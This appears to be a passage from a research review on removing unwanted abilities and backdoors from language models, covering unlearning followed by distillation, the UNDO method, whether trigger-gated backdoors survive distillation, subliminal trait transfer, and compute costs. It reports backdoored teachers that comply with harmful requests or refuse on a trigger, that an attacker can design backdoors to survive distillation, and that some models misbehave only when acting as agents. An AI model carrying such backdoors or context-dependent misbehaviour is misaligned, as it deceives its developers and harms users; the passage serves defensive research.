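Distillation can start from a model that has already learned the unwanted ability. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a randomly initialized network to match the suppressed model's probabilities on unlabeled pretraining text. The new network kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted one much more slowly than the suppressed model did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

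How well distillation works depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU produced a teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Training the model to spread its probabilities evenly on unwanted text instead produced a teacher with 80% and 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was less resistant to relearning than the student distilled from the other teacher, but more resistant than the RMU teacher itself.

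Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights and $\beta$ scales them. The setting $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which discards the old weights completely. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 and a random value of 0.20 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. Distillation then continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's wanted performance or has gone through the pretraining text once.

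More damage gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to computation, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55. The amount of random noise mattered less than $\alpha$.

At its strongest, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation. But the researchers counted only training steps, and in distillation the teacher must also process the text. If the teacher is as large as the student, this adds about a third to the computation in each step, which raises the range to 80% to 107%. UNDO more clearly reduces the amount of labeling, because the unlearning step needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

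UNDO was less impressive on a model in practical use. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning dangerous biology and computer security, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

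### What a student learns about a trigger

Distillation should remove a conditional policy if the trigger never appears in the transfer data, the text used for distillation. In the toy backdoor from the discussion of unrelated training, the network's scores are $n + g(x)u$, and the gate $g(x)$ is zero without the trigger. The teacher's outputs on the transfer data therefore depend only on $n$. A student with random starting weights learns $n$, and nothing in the data trains it to build the gate or the unwanted part $u$. It insults the user 0.25% of the time with or without the trigger, even if the developer doesn't know that the backdoor exists.

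The result is different for a partly damaged copy, and it depends on $\alpha$. Suppose UNDO shrinks both the gate's response and $u$ by the factor $1-\alpha$, and distillation repairs only $n$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the trigger then adds 0.4 × 4.8 = 1.92 to the insult's score instead of 12, and the probability of an insult is 1.7%. With $\alpha = 0.25$, it adds 0.75 × 9 = 6.75, and the probability is still 68%. These results are predictions, because Lee and colleagues did not test UNDO on backdoors.

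Experiments mostly support the basic argument. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled each of six backdoored Llama 2 models into a clean one, using a standard set of instructions in which the triggers were rare or absent. The backdoors made the teachers comply with harmful requests. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10.3% to 93.3%, and the students' from 0.7% to 5.7%. Most of the teachers had weak backdoors, so the most informative result is from the strongest one, whose student had an attack success rate of 2.0%.

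The type of distillation also matters. A student can train on text sampled from the teacher, or on the teacher's full probabilities, which contain information about words the teacher did not choose. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using teachers that refused every request when a trigger was present. Students trained on sampled answers to ordinary instructions refused at most 3% of triggered requests, while students trained on the teacher's probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5%. These high rates come from a trigger made of words that are common in the transfer data, so the teacher's probabilities could reveal some of the backdoor's effects. De Muri and colleagues also found that an attacker who can guess the transfer data can design a backdoor to survive distillation.

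The same students did pick up knowledge from sampled text. A 600-million-parameter Qwen student scored 56.3% on a science test after training only on number sequences from a teacher that had been trained for the test, compared with 47.4% when the teacher had not. Such knowledge may affect a teacher's outputs on many inputs, whereas a closed gate affects very few.

If the transfer data do contain the trigger, the protection can disappear. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger in 5% of the transfer prompts. Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor from these 150 examples even without a teacher, as long as the trigger came at the end of the instruction. The Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but their students responded to it only at the end.

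This is a serious limitation when the trigger is a common situation. Some models behave well in chat but misbehave when they act as agents. A developer who wants the student to be a capable agent must include agent tasks in the transfer data, and the teacher may then demonstrate the misbehavior along with the skill. The developer would then need to suppress the behavior before distillation.

### Subliminal learning

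In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A teacher model, instructed to love cats, continued lists of random numbers. The researchers removed every answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a student, a copy of the same base model, on the rest. The student sometimes became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

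A short derivation shows why a shared starting point can cause this. Suppose that the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change $\delta$. For an unrelated input $x$, let $J(x)$ list how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by

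$$\Delta = \eta\sum_x J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\sum_x \lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step, the student's step either moves the student toward the trait or has no effect on it. A student with different starting weights has a different $J(x)$, so the guarantee does not hold.

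For example, suppose that fine-tuning raised two of the teacher's weights by 1. The teacher's output on number lists has a sensitivity of 0.1 to the first weight, which controls the trait, and 1 to the second, so the output rises by 1.1. A student that learns to match this output by gradient descent raises the two weights by 0.11 and 1.09, so it acquires about a tenth of the change that produced the trait. If the trait were behind a backdoor whose gate was fully closed on number lists, the sensitivity to the first weight would be zero and the student would acquire none of that change.

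In real models, a behavior tied to a trigger can evidently pass to a student through data that contains neither. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. Students starting from the same base model then learned to match the teachers' probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences, with no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers, and never on other prompts. The rate ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% across three students. To strengthen the effect, the researchers had kept only the half of the sequences most typical of each teacher.

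Transfer through sampled numbers took far more data. With 4.5 million sequences, the student first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%. A calculation with the toy model shows why sampling needs so much data. If the gate is open by 0.001 on clean inputs, the probability of an insult rises only from 0.247% to 0.250%. This difference is directly visible in the teacher's probabilities, but in sampled replies it is smaller than the random error until there are about 2.8 million of them.

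Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, disappeared with full-weight fine-tuning, and usually weakened when the system prompt changed between training and testing. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found it with full-weight fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model, so subliminal learning does not require LoRA.

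They also found that a shared starting point makes transfer much stronger but is not essential. When the teacher and student came from the same pretrained model, the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs, by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, it did so in 19% of runs, and the median was 0.8 points. Other tests of transfer between different models gave mixed results. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work that found modest transfer through number sequences in a few cases, and other work in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, and Dubiński and colleagues could not pass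 a letter-counting skill from a Qwen model to a Nemotron model.

The advantage of an unrelated student was less clear when students trained on the teacher's probabilities. In that setting, Tang and colleagues found that preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies. Much of this transfer came through the probabilities of animal names, which the teacher raised even in text about other subjects. When the researchers left those names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to a 410-million-parameter one.

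A fresh network trained on sampled text is therefore the safest student, though it learns wanted skills more slowly than it would from the teacher's probabilities. UNDO lacks both protections because its student is a damaged copy of the teacher and learns from those probabilities. Suppressing the behavior first should reduce the risk, but a developer can only suppress a behavior they know about.

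### Costs as models grow

The main difference in cost is whether a method requires another pretraining run. The estimates below assume that the student is as large as the teacher and that distillation into a fresh network uses as much text as pretraining:

| Method | Computation, relative to one pretraining run | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning in place | Very small | A small sample of text |
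| Filtering before pretraining | About 1% extra | A classifier for the whole dataset |
| Filtering after discovering a problem | About 101%, since the model must be retrained | A classifier for the whole dataset |
| Unlearning, then distilling into a fresh network | About 133% | A small sample of text |
| UNDO at its strongest | 80% to 107% | A small sample of text |

As models grow, filtering the data before training takes less computation relative to the training itself. The classifier of O'Brien and colleagues used 0.83% of the computation needed to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering computation depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained, so for a model ten times as large trained on the same text, the share would be about 0.08%.

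If developers use 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times as many parameters takes 100 times as much computation to retrain or distill from scratch. Unlearning in place on a fixed set of examples takes only ten times as much. However, many developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. For them, unlearning is the only extra step, though only the small model is then protected.

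RMU, which takes less compute than filtering, also seems to work less well on larger models. Rathi and Radford retrained models of several sizes on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. Larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining after both filtering and RMU, but the decline was steeper with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than undoing token removal, though only 1.5 times fewer than undoing document filtering.

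Discarding text may also do more harm as models grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* found that when text is limited, training a language model on unfiltered data can work best. The paper studied filters for quality rather than safety, but a safety filter that also removes harmless documents could deprive a large model of text it would have learned from. The filtering experiments stop at 6.9 billion parameters, and Lee and colleagues distilled into fresh networks of only about 100 million, so estimates of these methods' drawbacks for the largest current models are extrapolations.
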